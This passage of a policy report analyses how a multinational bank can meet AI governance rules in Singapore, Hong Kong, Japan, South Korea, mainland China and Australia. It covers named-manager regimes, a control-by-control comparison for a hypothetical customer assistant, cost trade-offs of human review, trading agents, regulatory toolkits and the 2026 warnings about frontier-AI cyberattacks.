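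Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, whether a bank's Seoul office can rely on head office's compliance work could depend on whether it is a subsidiary or a branch. The draft decree treated a deployer as having met its duties if the developer had already met them. If the London parent builds a loan-scoring model and supplies it to a Seoul subsidiary, the parent may count as the developer and the subsidiary may be able to rely on its work. A Seoul branch is the same company as the parent, so it has no other company to rely on. The bank would have to meet the duties itself, although the work could still be done in London.

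South Korean financial rules limit reliance on head office in a more practical way. Since 2013 they have let financial firms outsource data processing abroad, including to a head office, subject to reporting and security conditions. But network separation rules still govern how a firm's Seoul office connects its internal systems to outside ones, and a validation report from a London head office, however thorough, does not give the Seoul office permission to connect.

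### Why named managers limit reliance on a committee

Several of these countries also require firms to name the managers responsible for particular parts of the business. They introduced these rules out of concern that when a large firm failed its customers, no individual could be held responsible because committees had made the decisions.

| | What the regime requires | Where it applies | What the individual risks |
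|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: Financial Accountability Regime | Firms register directors and senior executives; larger firms also file maps of who is responsible for what | Banks since March 2024; insurers and pension funds since March 2025 | Loss of deferred pay; disqualification |
| Hong Kong: managers-in-charge | Firms name a manager for each of eight core functions, including risk management and information technology | Firms licensed by the SFC, since 2017 | Disciplinary action by the SFC |
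| Singapore: individual accountability guidelines | Firms identify the senior managers responsible for core functions | Financial institutions, since September 2021 | No direct penalty; consequences for the firm's assessment and the manager's career |
| South Korea: responsibility maps | Firms file a document that assigns internal control duties to each executive | Banks and financial holding companies first, by January 2025; other firms in stages | Sanctions for failing to manage the assigned duties |

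Under Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, an accountable person must take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to the firm's prudential standing and material breaches of certain financial laws. Suppose the London bank's group committee switches the assistant to a new model on a Friday, and over the weekend the assistant gives 3,000 Australian customers wrong information about hardship relief on their loans. The executive who runs the bank's retail business in Sydney can say that London approved the model, but APRA and ASIC will ask what she knew about the change, whether she could have delayed it and how quickly she could have stopped the assistant.

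Her answers depend on how head office designed the system. MAS's draft referred to "kill switches", controls that disable an AI system immediately. ASIFMA warned that these may not be feasible for some systems and asked when MAS would expect a true kill switch and when alternatives would do, such as limiting the number of requests, sending them to another system or switching off only part of the service. The last option is especially useful for a group, because a manager in Sydney could stop the assistant for Australian customers without affecting anyone else. If the only switch shuts it down worldwide, London is unlikely to let her use it. If she has to phone London at 10 a.m. on a Saturday, Singapore or Sydney time, it will be the middle of the night in London.

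Only some of the regimes require the responsible person to live locally. MAS's individual accountability guidelines cover managers based on their responsibilities, wherever they work, which supports ASIFMA's request for a regional risk officer. Hong Kong requires a bank's chief executive and at least one alternate to ordinarily live there. Japan has no close equivalent of these regimes, but it requires a foreign company doing continuous business there to have a representative who lives in the country.

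A bank can therefore place a specialist abroad, but in some markets it still needs a senior local person. That person doesn't have to know in detail how the model works, but does need to understand what it does for local customers, get warning of changes and have a real power to refuse. An internal auditor can test whether that power is real by looking for group tools that a local office has delayed, restricted or rejected. If a bank has rolled out 60 tools in five years and no office has ever asked for a change, local offices probably can't refuse in practice.

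### Duplication against distance

Firms' strongest argument for relying on head office's review is that it saves time and makes better use of expertise. Suppose the London bank has 300 AI uses that could do serious harm, and a committee of eight spends an hour on each, for a total of 2,400 hours of staff time. Repeating the full review in six Asian markets would add 14,400 hours. Spending 15 minutes per use on local questions alone, such as language, local law and the number of customers affected, would add 3,600. The shorter review may also be better, since local generalists are unlikely to find a flaw in the model that the specialists in London missed, but they may well know that customers in Seoul use the assistant differently.

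Central committees are also supervised. Britain has had its own regime for senior bank managers since 2016, so an executive in London who approves a bad system may have to answer for it to British supervisors. A group can reasonably ask why MAS or APRA should repeat those supervisors' work.

A host supervisor's problem is that British supervisors care mainly about Britain and the safety of the whole group. If Singapore provides 2% of the bank's customers, the London committee may sensibly rank a fault that affects only Singapore below faults in larger markets, and may never discuss it. MAS can demand answers from the bank's Singapore office and limit the bank's business there, but it has far less power over a committee member in London who has never worked for that office. Bank secrecy or privacy law may also delay records, and the model may have changed by the time they arrive.

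Firms and supervisors are each right about different parts of the work. Repeating technical tests on the same model wastes effort, unless the local version has different data, instructions or languages. But local staff need to know how the model affects local customers and be able to stop it, because head office can't do either well from far away. In its letter, ASIFMA came close to this division when it asked MAS to accept global structures that show local adaptation. The two sides still disagree about proof, because a supervisor will want more of it from a branch of 20 people than the group may think a branch that small justifies.

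Banking has a precedent for supervisors sharing technical work. Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need if supervisors approve those models. In 2003 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published principles for banks that needed approval in several countries. It told supervisors to avoid redundant and uncoordinated approval and validation work, while leaving host supervisors responsible for the subsidiaries in their own countries. The six Asia-Pacific jurisdictions appear to have no comparable arrangement for AI. Such an arrangement would be harder to run because capital models change rarely and feed into one agreed calculation, whereas a bank may update a customer assistant every few weeks and each supervisor worries about a different kind of mistake.

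## Which requirements one system can meet: a customer assistant in six markets

Suppose the London bank's assistant, which answers questions about accounts, can now also suggest investment products, such as a bond fund for a customer who keeps large savings in a current account. This example applies real rules to a hypothetical bank. One system can meet eight of the ten controls compared below. The other two, on where data goes and which model answers, usually lead the bank to run a second system, mainly because of mainland China.

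The comparison assumes that the bank buys its model from an outside company and offers the assistant to the public through a licensed office in each market. It assumes that in Hong Kong the investment suggestions come from the group's securities company, because the SFC addressed its circular on generative AI to the firms it licenses. It also assumes that the assistant does not assess loans and that the group is large enough for Japan's FSA to apply its model risk principles. For a smaller bank, all four of Japan's "expected" entries would become "absent".

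In the table, "required" means a binding rule mandates the control, and "expected" means an authority asks for it in guidance. "Absent" means no binding rule or guidance specifically calls for it, though general law on fair treatment, complaints and negligence still applies.

| Control | Singapore | Hong Kong | Japan | South Korea | Mainland China | Australia | How the demands combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
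| Inventory entry | Expected | Absent | Expected | Absent | Required | Required | Add up |
| Risk rating | Expected | Expected | Expected | Required | Required | Required | Add up |
| Testing before launch | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | Required | Required | Add up |
| Human review of advice | Expected | Expected | Absent | Expected | Absent | Absent | Differ in degree |
| Telling customers they face an AI | Expected | Expected | Absent | Required | Required | Absent | Differ in degree |
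| Labelling output | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required | Required | Absent | Add up |
| Explanation and complaints | Expected | Expected | Absent | Expected | Required | Absent | Differ in degree |
| Vendor contract terms | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | Required | Required | Add up |
| Data location | Absent | Expected | Absent | Required | Required | Required | Conflict in practice |
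| Model choice | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required | Required | Absent | Conflict in practice |

Of the 60 entries, 19 are "required", 22 "expected" and 19 "absent". Mainland China has nine of the "required" entries, and South Korea and Australia have five each. Singapore and Hong Kong have none, but each has seven "expected" entries. A bank that read only the statutes would find almost nothing it had to do in those two cities, but would probably do badly in its first inspection.

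Several entries are judgement calls. Freshfields' *Hong Kong financial regulators issue rules on the use of AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, calls the SFC's circular mandatory and the HKMA's circulars not legally binding. Both count as "expected" here, because the SFC would have to punish a firm under its conduct rules rather than under the circular. The two "absent" entries for inventories are the least certain, because the HKMA's ART framework and the FSC's revised guidelines are recent, and an examiner in Hong Kong or Seoul could reasonably ask for a list of AI uses anyway.

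Australia's entries often record a requirement close to the control rather than the control itself. For instance, APRA's standards call for a register of important suppliers rather than a list of AI uses, and for tests of security rather than accuracy. In Singapore, the disclosure and explanation entries come partly from the principles MAS published in 2018. Freshfields says these encourage firms to disclose their use of AI proactively and to give people a way to appeal against AI-driven decisions.

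### Five controls that add up

The bank can meet five of the ten controls by combining every authority's requirements. For example, it needs only one inventory entry for the assistant, with extra fields for the markets that require them.

That entry can hold several risk ratings. Singapore rates the assistant's impact, complexity and reliance. Seoul records whether it is high-impact AI, and Sydney records whether it supports a critical operation. Shanghai classifies the data it uses. These assessments do not have to agree, because each is used for a different decision.

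The investment feature makes the assistant's risk harder to rate in Singapore. ASIFMA asked MAS to clarify whether AI that firms use in regulated activities should automatically count as high-risk. Advising customers on funds is such an activity, so a cautious bank would give the feature its top rating until MAS settles the point. The bank can keep lighter controls on general questions, such as those about overdraft fees, by recording them and investment suggestions as two separate uses of the assistant. The split also helps in Hong Kong, where the HKMA asks banks, in *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), to define the scope of a customer-facing application clearly so that it does not spread into unintended areas.

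Tests accumulate in the same way. The SFC is concerned about answers that change with a question's wording, the HKMA about unfair bias against groups of customers, APRA about security, and China's authorities about forbidden content. If the bank writes 300 investment questions and words each in five ways, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each answer needs 75 hours to mark all 1,500. The bank can show the same results to examiners in Hong Kong and Singapore, provided its offices there use the same model and instructions.

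In March 2026 Singapore's banking association published a handbook on safeguards for generative AI, drawing on more than 30 uses at its members, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* (2026). An accompanying spreadsheet shows where in a system's life each safeguard belongs. The two worked cases cover summarising documents and writing code, where an employee can usually check the result before any customer depends on it, so they offer the bank less help with investment suggestions.

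Only South Korea and China require labels, and one export function can meet both sets of rules. No other market forbids labels, so the bank can use the visible label in all six.

One contract can also combine the terms needed for all six markets, but only if the supplier agrees to them. The bank wants notice of model changes, help during inspections, a plan for outages and the right to end the contract. According to Freshfields, the SFC also requires firms to divide risk clearly with their AI suppliers and, where possible, to seek indemnities. A single group contract gives the bank more bargaining power than six small ones. An indemnity would cover some of the bank's losses after bad advice, but the SFC could still discipline the bank's securities company.

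### Three controls that differ in degree

For three controls, the bank can level up to the strictest version that any authority asks for.

Telling customers that they are talking to an AI is the cheapest requirement to meet. Freshfields notes that the SFC wants this disclosure each time a customer interacts with the model, so a sentence in the account-opening documents is not enough. The group meets this requirement with a common notice at the start of every chat, including in Japan and Australia, where no authority asks for it.

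The HKMA is strictest on explanation and complaints, because it expects banks to let customers opt out or at least request a review. As technology develops, it will also accept other measures that have the same effect as an opt-out. If the bank lets customers reach a person on request in all six markets, it probably also satisfies China's rule on complaints channels and provides the appeal route that MAS encourages.

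Human review of advice is the expensive requirement, and law firms differ on when the SFC expects it to happen. According to MinterEllison's *SFC Stresses the Importance of Human Oversight in Using AI*, a person must check the output before the firm communicates it to the user. According to Freshfields, the check comes before anyone acts on the output.

If the assistant makes 96,000 suggestions a year and 10% of them lead to an order, the bank would need 96,000 checks under the first reading and perhaps 9,600 under the second. MinterEllison's reading fits the SFC's aim better, because a client who reads a false statement about a fund may act on it through another broker. The bank should plan for that reading and ask the SFC before relying on the other.

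The two firms also differ on notifications. Freshfields lists a duty to notify the SFC of any change to the model, while MinterEllison refers to the existing notification rules for licensed firms, as does Davis Polk's *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks*. If the supplier updates its model every month, the bank would send 12 notices a year under the first reading and perhaps one, at launch, under the second. Either way, the duty applies only to the Hong Kong office and does not affect the system itself.

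### Two controls that push the bank to a second system

One regional data centre in Singapore can meet most of the data location requirements. China is the exception, because a retail bank there would soon need a security assessment to send its customers' account details abroad.

Model choice is harder still, because of China's model filing and South Korea's network separation rule.

None of the ten controls, including these two, is a conflict in the strict sense, in which one country requires what another forbids. If the CAC accepted the global model and approved the data transfers, and the FSC granted an exemption, one system could serve all six markets. But the bank would depend on three permissions from two governments. The Korean exemption expires after a fixed period, and a change of model could reopen the Chinese filing.

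The bank could also choose a Chinese model with downloadable weights that has already completed the filing. It could run one copy in Shanghai, one in its Seoul data centre and one in Singapore for the other four markets. Chinese customers' data would stay in China, the Seoul copy would need no internet connection, and using the same model in every office would avoid much of the duplicated testing.

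The model may be weaker than the one the group prefers, and managers in Sydney or London may not accept the supplier. If the bank modifies the model, it may also need its own filing. It would still have to secure and update three installations. No authority outside China is known to forbid this arrangement for banks, so the obstacles are mostly commercial and political.

The count also leaves out suppliers' terms. If the bank builds the assistant on Claude, Anthropic's policy does not allow the bank to use it in Hong Kong, although the table lists no Hong Kong rule on model choice.

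### When one strict version is cheaper

Even where one system can meet every requirement, the bank may prefer two versions, because the strictest control, such as human review, costs money in markets that don't require it. This example treats Hong Kong as the one strict market and the other five as lenient, and leaves out China's model filing for now.

Let F be the yearly fixed cost of one version of the assistant, including its engineers, tests and monitoring. Let e be the extra yearly cost of checking advice in each lenient market. Hong Kong's checks cost the same either way, so they don't affect the comparison.

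- One strict version for all six markets costs F + 5e.
- Two versions, one strict and one lenient, cost 2F.

One version is cheaper when F + 5e is less than 2F, that is, when e is less than F/5. If F is US$2.0 million, one version is cheaper when e is below US$0.4 million per lenient market. These figures, like the others in this example, are illustrative and do not come from any bank.

Suppose a check takes five minutes and an employee costs US$50 an hour, so each check costs about US$4.17.

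| Suggestions to check in each lenient market, per year | e | One strict version | Two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | US$0.1 million | US$2.5 million | US$4.0 million |
| 96,000 | US$0.4 million | US$4.0 million | US$4.0 million |
| 192,000 | US$0.8 million | US$6.0 million | US$4.0 million |

Splitting the assistant into separate versions becomes worthwhile above about 263 suggestions a day in each lenient market. A private bank with a few thousand clients would probably stay below that and use one strict version. A retail bank with millions of customers would soon exceed it. At the US$4 million a year per market assumed in the earlier arbitrage example, one strict version would cost US$22 million, and the bank would certainly split.

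The formula probably overstates the cost of a second version. Engineers can switch human review on for Hong Kong and off elsewhere, while all the markets share the model, most tests and the monitoring. If the second version adds only a quarter of F, or US$0.5 million, the dividing line falls to US$0.1 million per market. Levelling up therefore makes most sense for controls that cost little to run, such as a notice in the chat window, and for controls that are hard to switch off by country, such as the way the bank trains or documents a model.

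However, the formula leaves out the money that checks save. If reviewers in a lenient market catch 500 errors a year that would each have cost the bank US$300 in compensation and complaint handling, the checks save US$150,000. That reduces an e of US$0.4 million to US$0.25 million, which makes one strict version cheaper again. Some customers lose money on bad advice and never complain, so the bank's accounts will understate the value of the checks.

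### When a separate model is compulsory

The comparison fails when the strict rule concerns the model itself. If the CAC will not accept the global model, and the bank does not want a Chinese model in its other offices, then F + 5e is the cost of a system the bank cannot lawfully offer in Shanghai. The bank has to pay for two versions even if the extra running cost is zero.

The firm can then decide on human review separately for the markets that still share the global model. The Chinese version can leave out the Hong Kong check, so one fewer lenient market bears its cost. If the Seoul office also has to run its own model inside its data centre, only three lenient markets remain on the global model.

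| Compulsory separate models | Check advice in every market that shares the global model | Add a version without the check | Checking everywhere is cheaper while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | F + 5e | 2F | US$0.40 million |
| China | 2F + 4e | 3F | US$0.50 million |
| China and South Korea | 3F + 3e | 4F | US$0.67 million |

Suppose e is US$0.45 million. If no market requires a separate model, the bank saves US$0.25 million a year by running a lenient version beside the strict one. Once China needs its own model, the bank saves US$0.2 million by keeping the Hong Kong check in all other markets. Requiring one separate version can therefore make a second, voluntary one less attractive. This assumes each version costs the same. A small Shanghai team would probably have to build local tests and safeguards from scratch, so its version could cost more than F.

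### If the assistant could place trades

Now suppose the assistant becomes an agent that can buy and sell funds for the customer. The bank could design it in two main ways. The customer could either confirm each order before the agent sends it, or give a standing instruction, such as "keep 60% of my savings in shares", and let the agent trade without asking. The second design is close to discretionary portfolio management, which generally requires a different licence from the one for advice.

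The two designs also differ in how they provide human control. A customer who taps "confirm" has approved the order but has not checked whether the agent's description of the fund is true. The SFC expects the firm to check that, so customer confirmation doesn't replace staff review in Hong Kong. It may still satisfy authorities elsewhere that mainly want a person to keep control of the decision.

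Some of the "absent" entries for human review would also change. Australia's market integrity rules require brokers to be able to suspend automated orders immediately, and China requires investors to report programme trading before they start. Both requirements apply whether or not an AI produces the orders. The second design would be hard to reconcile with the principle of South Korea's FSC that AI is an aid to people. Freshfields described the FSC's earlier guidelines, from 2021, as prohibiting fully autonomous decisions.

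Singapore and Hong Kong have more detailed guidance for AI agents. The handbook that MAS published in March recommends that firms give weight to an agent's autonomy when rating its risk and track every tool and access right it has, according to Mayer Brown. It also recommends limited rollouts and human approval of higher-risk actions. That month, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner advised organisations to give agents the minimum access they need and to keep a person involved in decisions that significantly affect individuals. In July, CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) reported that agents in wealth management could soon face more safety checks before they carry out a task.

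A single agent can follow all this advice because the recommendations can mostly be combined. For instance, the bank could let the agent read balances and place fund orders but not change a customer's address or add a new payee. The bank would have to add those permissions to the agent's inventory entry and update the entry whenever an engineer gave the agent a new tool.

The cost comparison changes more. Suppose each lenient market has 50,000 customers who use the agent, each customer places ten orders a year, and an employee needs two minutes to approve an order. Each market then needs 500,000 approvals a year, and e is about US$0.83 million, twice the dividing line. Even if a trading agent doubled F to US$4.0 million, the line would rise to US$0.8 million, and the bank would still save a little by running a separate version for the strict market.

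If staff approve only the riskiest 5% of orders, e drops to about US$42,000 and one version for all six markets is far cheaper. The approval threshold therefore matters more than the number of markets. It should apply to each customer's total for the day. If staff instead reviewed each order above S$20,000, an agent could avoid review by splitting a S$50,000 purchase into three orders.

Reviewing the assistant's actions afterwards protects customers less once it can trade. If it gives a wrong answer about fees, the bank can correct the answer and apologise. The bank usually cannot cancel a completed trade, and has to buy back the fund at the current price. Singapore's general framework for AI agents recommends ways to roll back an agent's actions, according to Mayer Brown. This works for a changed setting but not for a sale to someone else. The HKMA's fallback of a review on request would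 therefore protect customers less than a choice they make before the agent acts.

The bank cannot blame the software either. In The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026), Raymond Chan, the HKMA's head of enforcement, said the regulator would never accept the excuse that a machine had caused problems it found in a bank's internal controls. He was speaking about AI that sometimes makes decisions instead of only assisting.

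An outage is also more dangerous halfway through a sequence of trades. If the supplier's model fails after the agent sells a customer's old fund but before it buys the new one, the customer holds cash while prices move. In Sydney the bank could switch to a second model that it has already tested, or have staff finish the trades by hand. In Shanghai the second model would also have to be filed, and in Seoul the bank's exemption would have to cover it. The bank therefore has to arrange separate backup models for Shanghai and Seoul, the two markets where it was already most likely to run a separate system.

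## Whether company practice carries safety norms to other countries

If the London bank has staff check investment suggestions in all six markets because Hong Kong's SFC expects it, customers in Sydney get a safeguard that no Australian authority requested. In this way, companies may spread safety norms, the shared expectations about how to build, test and supervise AI. This is the company-driven half of Bradford's Brussels effect. But regulators also copy one another and react to the same events, so two countries can end up with similar practices without any company spreading them.

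### Four routes for one norm

A norm can spread between countries through a corporate group's own policies, toolkits that firms write with a regulator, regulators that borrow from one another, or suppliers' contracts. For example, MAS's expectation that firms keep an AI inventory could spread to Manila, even though MAS has no authority over local banks there.

| Channel | How the inventory could reach Manila | What could stop it |
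|---|---|---|
| Group policy | A group with a Singapore office makes its Manila branch list its AI uses | Local managers leave entries out |
| Toolkit | A Manila bank downloads a Singapore handbook and copies its method | Nobody in Manila has to read it |
| Borrowing between regulators | The Philippine central bank adapts Singapore's guidelines | It may lack the staff to examine banks on them |
| Vendor contract | A supplier that lists AI features for Singapore customers sends the list to everyone | The supplier gives the list only to customers that can insist |

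Group policy is the most direct route. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) reports that DBS tracks all its AI models in a central repository. *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026) reports that the bank has also been trying out AI agents at its offices in Singapore, Hong Kong and elsewhere. An agent in the Hong Kong office should therefore appear in the Singapore repository. But group policy covers only the group's own offices, and it gives rival banks no reason to copy DBS.

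Regulators have borrowed this norm before, though slowly, since Japan's model risk principles followed the American guidance by ten years.

The evidence on vendor contracts is the thinnest, because companies rarely publish them. In principle, a supplier with 5,000 customers might find it easier to warn all of them about a new AI feature than to track the 40 that negotiated the right to a warning. Strong suppliers can also impose their own terms on banks, as Anthropic did in Hong Kong.

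### Singapore's MindForge toolkit

The toolkit MAS published on 20 March 2026 is a good place to look for norms that companies carry abroad, because most of the firms behind it are foreign. MAS launched Project MindForge in mid-2023 to study generative AI in banking, and later widened it to insurance, asset management and all types of AI. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Project MindForge* lists the members of the second phase, which produced the toolkit: 12 banks, eight insurers and four capital-market firms. Seventeen of these 24 belong to groups headquartered outside Singapore, including Citi, MUFG, UBS, Manulife, BlackRock and two London-based banks, HSBC and Standard Chartered. Five industry associations also took part, along with Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all sell AI services to financial firms.

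According to Yeo, the toolkit consists of a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page operational handbook and 23 pages of case studies. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* sets out the 17 "considerations" in the executive handbook. They cover the board's responsibilities, the AI inventory, the rating of each use, vendor assessment and contracts, testing before launch, monitoring, system changes and staff training.

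DBS, Julius Baer, Prudential and an anonymous investment firm contributed the case studies. DBS described CodeBuddy, a coding assistant for its programmers that it introduced in phases, with human oversight and strict limits on data. Outsiders cannot check whether the anonymous firm does what its case study describes.

MAS mostly chose the subjects, and the firms worked out the methods. MAS explained in *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) that the operational handbook's four sections match its proposed guidelines, and that updates will reflect its supervisory expectations. The collaboration began before MindForge. Between 2020 and 2023, MAS worked with financial, consulting and technology companies on a method for applying its 2018 principles. A foreign bank that copied the handbook would therefore adopt Singapore's supervisory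 agenda, in a form that 24 large firms found workable.

No other regulator appears to have adopted the toolkit or told its firms to use it. The title of QA Financial's *MAS sets global AI testing benchmark* implies otherwise, but the article's evidence is the size of the firms that took part, which doesn't show that the toolkit is used abroad. *A Global Playbook for AI Risk Management in Financial Services* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a consultancy paper, ranks MindForge beside the EU's AI Act and the NIST framework. It dates the handbook to January 2026, although the executive handbook came out in November 2025 and the other two parts in March. Still, the paper suggests another way MindForge could spread, since consultants may include it in the advice they sell to banks that have never dealt with MAS.

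Hong Kong's HKMA wrote its own framework, ART, which concentrates on accountability, resilience and trust, according to Compliance Week's *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI* (2026). ART appeared too soon after MAS's final guidelines to have copied them, but the HKMA could have borrowed from MAS's draft, which had been public for 11 months, or built on its own earlier circulars.

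Singapore and Hong Kong are also doing similar work on AI agents, but both are responding to the same technology, and neither authority is known to have copied the other. MAS and a group of firms proposed their software checkpoints for agents in July. *Know your agent* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the HKMA launched Project SAGE in November to address the governance and security risks of agents that make financial transactions. If the Singapore design spreads to other countries, payment companies may carry it there faster than banks. Lim reports that its case studies involve Visa and Mastercard, whose networks reach almost every country.

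Someone inside the 17 foreign groups could find out whether they use the toolkit at home. An auditor could check whether the Frankfurt or Manila office fills in the same inventory fields as the Singapore office, or sends suppliers the same questions. No such comparison appears to be public.

### Tools that regulators build together

The HKMA is working on a different kind of toolkit, in which regulators write the tests. *Project Noor* (2025) describes the work, which is led by the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. The BIS is building a prototype with the HKMA, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Saudi Central Bank. The prototype is meant to let supervisors check how transparent, fair and robust a bank's model is, using techniques known as explainable AI.

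These techniques identify which factors influenced a decision and how easily the decision would change. If a bank's model refuses a mortgage to someone who earns HK$40,000 a month, an examiner could rerun it with an income of HK$45,000, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes. The examiner could then do the same with the applicant's age and district. If the district matters more than the income, the examiner can ask the bank why. The London bank's assistant is harder to examine this way because it produces sentences rather than a score.

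Noor's audience seems to have widened. In August 2025 the BIS described Noor as a tool for supervisors and said it did not aim to set definitive standards. In September 2026 the HKMA's Eddie Yue said the toolkit would help both banks and regulators judge whether a particular AI use is reliable, Hong Kong China News Agency reported. Yue expected a prototype test in the last quarter of 2026 and hoped for a launch in early 2027.

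If banks get the testing tool that regulators designed, they could spread its use to other countries. A bank that expects an examiner in Hong Kong to use the tool will probably run it first. The bank could then run it on credit models in Singapore or Seoul, where no authority is a partner in the project. The partners have published no results yet, so nobody outside the project knows whether the tool finds faults that banks' own checks miss.

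In May 2026 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members include regulators from all six markets, published a set of tools for supervising AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes them as non-binding and applicable to the whole life of an AI system. IOSCO then surveyed firms on their governance, disclosure and record-keeping practices, and the survey stayed open until 26 June, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026). If IOSCO turns the answers into guidance, large firms' practices will reach countries where those firms have no office.

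Central banks have gone less far. EMEAP (2026), a forum of eleven central banks and monetary authorities in East Asia and the Pacific, reported that its governors discussed AI's risks to the financial system in July. They agreed to exchange views more closely on digital fraud and scams, but announced no common AI standard. The SEACEN Centre's *Governing Artificial Intelligence in ASEAN* (2026), a brief for central banks, describes a regional approach based on soft law and practical guidance, and uneven readiness among countries. A regulator with few AI specialists might welcome a ready-made handbook from Singapore and adopt its weak points too.

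### The 2026 warnings about frontier AI and cyberattacks

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find flaws in software. Several financial regulators issued similar warnings that spring, within weeks of one another. They feared that attackers with frontier models, the most capable available, would find and exploit flaws faster than banks could repair them.

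*Asia regulators monitor Anthropic's Mythos for potential banking risks* (Murdoch and Ngui, 2026) reported the HKMA's first response. A newsletter from GFMA (2026), the global alliance of trade associations that includes ASIFMA, lists the steps in Japan and Britain. The other dates come from notices by ASIC (2026) and the HKMA (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | HKMA | Says it has contacted major banks and will soon bring forward a new framework |
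| 24 April | Japan's FSA | Brings together the financial industry, IT suppliers and public bodies |
| 30 April | APRA | Writes to banks, insurers and pension funds |
| 8 May | ASIC | Calls on all licensed firms to strengthen their defences urgently |
| 15 May | UK Treasury, Bank of England and FCA | Issue a joint statement on what firms should do |
| 29 May | HKMA | Sends banks a circular |

The practical advice was also similar. Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* explains that attackers may now need much less time to exploit a flaw once it is known. Suppose a bank installs software fixes on the first of each month, and a supplier announces a flaw on the third. The bank is exposed for about a week if attackers need three weeks to write an attack, but for nearly four weeks if an AI model writes it in a day. MAS likewise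 told firms to close vulnerabilities quickly, as Tech Wire Asia reported.

Multinational banks probably did not cause this similarity. The authorities acted within six weeks, faster than most groups could agree on a new policy and apply it in several countries. They also pointed to the same outside cause. APRA named Mythos in its letter, and the HKMA's circular cited "several A.I. firms and research institutes" on what frontier models can do. British authorities gave the same warning at about the same time, so the cause is probably not specific to Asia.

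The regulators may have consulted one another, since several belong to the Basel Committee, which discussed the subject on 19 and 20 May. But most of the warnings were already out by then. The simplest explanation for the similarity is that Anthropic released a model that alarmed all the regulators at once. In that sense a company did drive the similarity, but it spread a danger across borders rather than a safety practice.

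Banks had more influence on the response. Reuters' *Association of Banks in Singapore monitoring potential threats from frontier AI models* (2026) reported that member banks were sharing intelligence and coordinating their defences. In Australia, ASIC and APRA held roundtables where more advanced firms shared lessons with less mature ones. Such meetings can spread methods that one bank has tested, even when the warning came from a regulator.

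### What happened when Europe tightened its privacy law

There is better data on whether companies carry privacy rules to other countries than on whether they carry AI rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and covers organisations in the EU, and others that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, a 2022 study by Christian Peukert and three co-authors, followed more than 110,000 websites from 12 months before the GDPR took effect to six months after.

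When someone opens a web page, the browser often also contacts other companies' servers, for example to load an advertisement or count visitors. The researchers found that websites made substantially fewer of these contacts after the law took effect, including websites that the law did not bind. The cuts were larger among less popular websites and for contacts that collected personal data.

This is good evidence that a strict rule can change conduct outside its legal reach. But because websites outside the EU also changed, the researchers could not use them as an unaffected comparison group, and other changes to web tracking in 2018 may explain part of the drop. They also found that Google lost less business than its smaller rivals and gained market share in web analytics and advertising. AI norms could likewise help large suppliers if banks drop small ones that cannot fill in a long questionnaire.

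The change may also fade. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 popular websites and found that use of outside technology suppliers fell by 15% for EU visitors in the week after the law took effect. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising, the category regulators examined most closely.

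Companies' legal promises spread to other countries less than their technical changes do. Jens Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* examined the privacy policies of nearly 700 American online services and found that many gave Europeans separate terms. Microsoft announced in May 2018 that it would extend the main GDPR rights to its consumer customers worldwide. Facebook instead changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer had a contract with its Irish company, which kept them outside the GDPR.

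A website can remove an outside tracker by deleting a line of code, but a bank that extends human review of AI decisions to another country has to pay reviewers every year. If even the removal of trackers faded within months where regulators were not watching closely, human review is unlikely to spread far on its own.

### Which norms travel

Inventories should carry over to other countries most easily, because a group needs one list to manage its own risk and adding an office costs little. Testing carries over only in part, because the London bank can reuse its test questions and pass marks in any office, but not its results.

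A firm can easily adopt a policy in every office that a person oversees the AI, but the practice is harder to spread. A large retail bank, for example, saves money by leaving out the SFC's check on investment advice in other countries.

Banks do very little to spread limits on dangerous AI capabilities to other countries. The developer, not the London bank, decides whether to train a model that can break into computer systems, how to test for that ability, and who may use it. All 17 considerations in the MindForge executive handbook concern how a firm uses AI, not whether a developer should release a model. South Korea's computing threshold does apply to developers, but a bank has nothing to copy from it into its group policy.

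Limits on who may use an AI model reach other countries through the product. When Anthropic or the US government imposes one, it affects a bank in Sydney even though Australia has passed no such law. The limit protects people only as long as the developer or government keeps it, and only against attackers who cannot get a similar model elsewhere.

Restricting access to AI models can also hurt defenders, because banks can use the same capabilities to find and repair flaws that attackers use to find and exploit them. Cyber Daily's *APRA instructs major lenders to share cyber insights* (2026) reported that, after overseas restrictions on models such as Mythos, APRA had asked large lenders to share tools and insights with smaller ones. It quoted Therese McCarthy Hockey, an APRA board member, describing frontier AI as "a third-party risk, a concentration risk and a sovereign access risk".

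Banks could press for such limits by, for instance, refusing to buy from a developer that does not publish its tests for hacking ability. They have a commercial reason to care about hacking, since they are targets, but much less reason to ask whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, because their customers and examiners are unlikely to raise it.

### Paper compliance and weak norms

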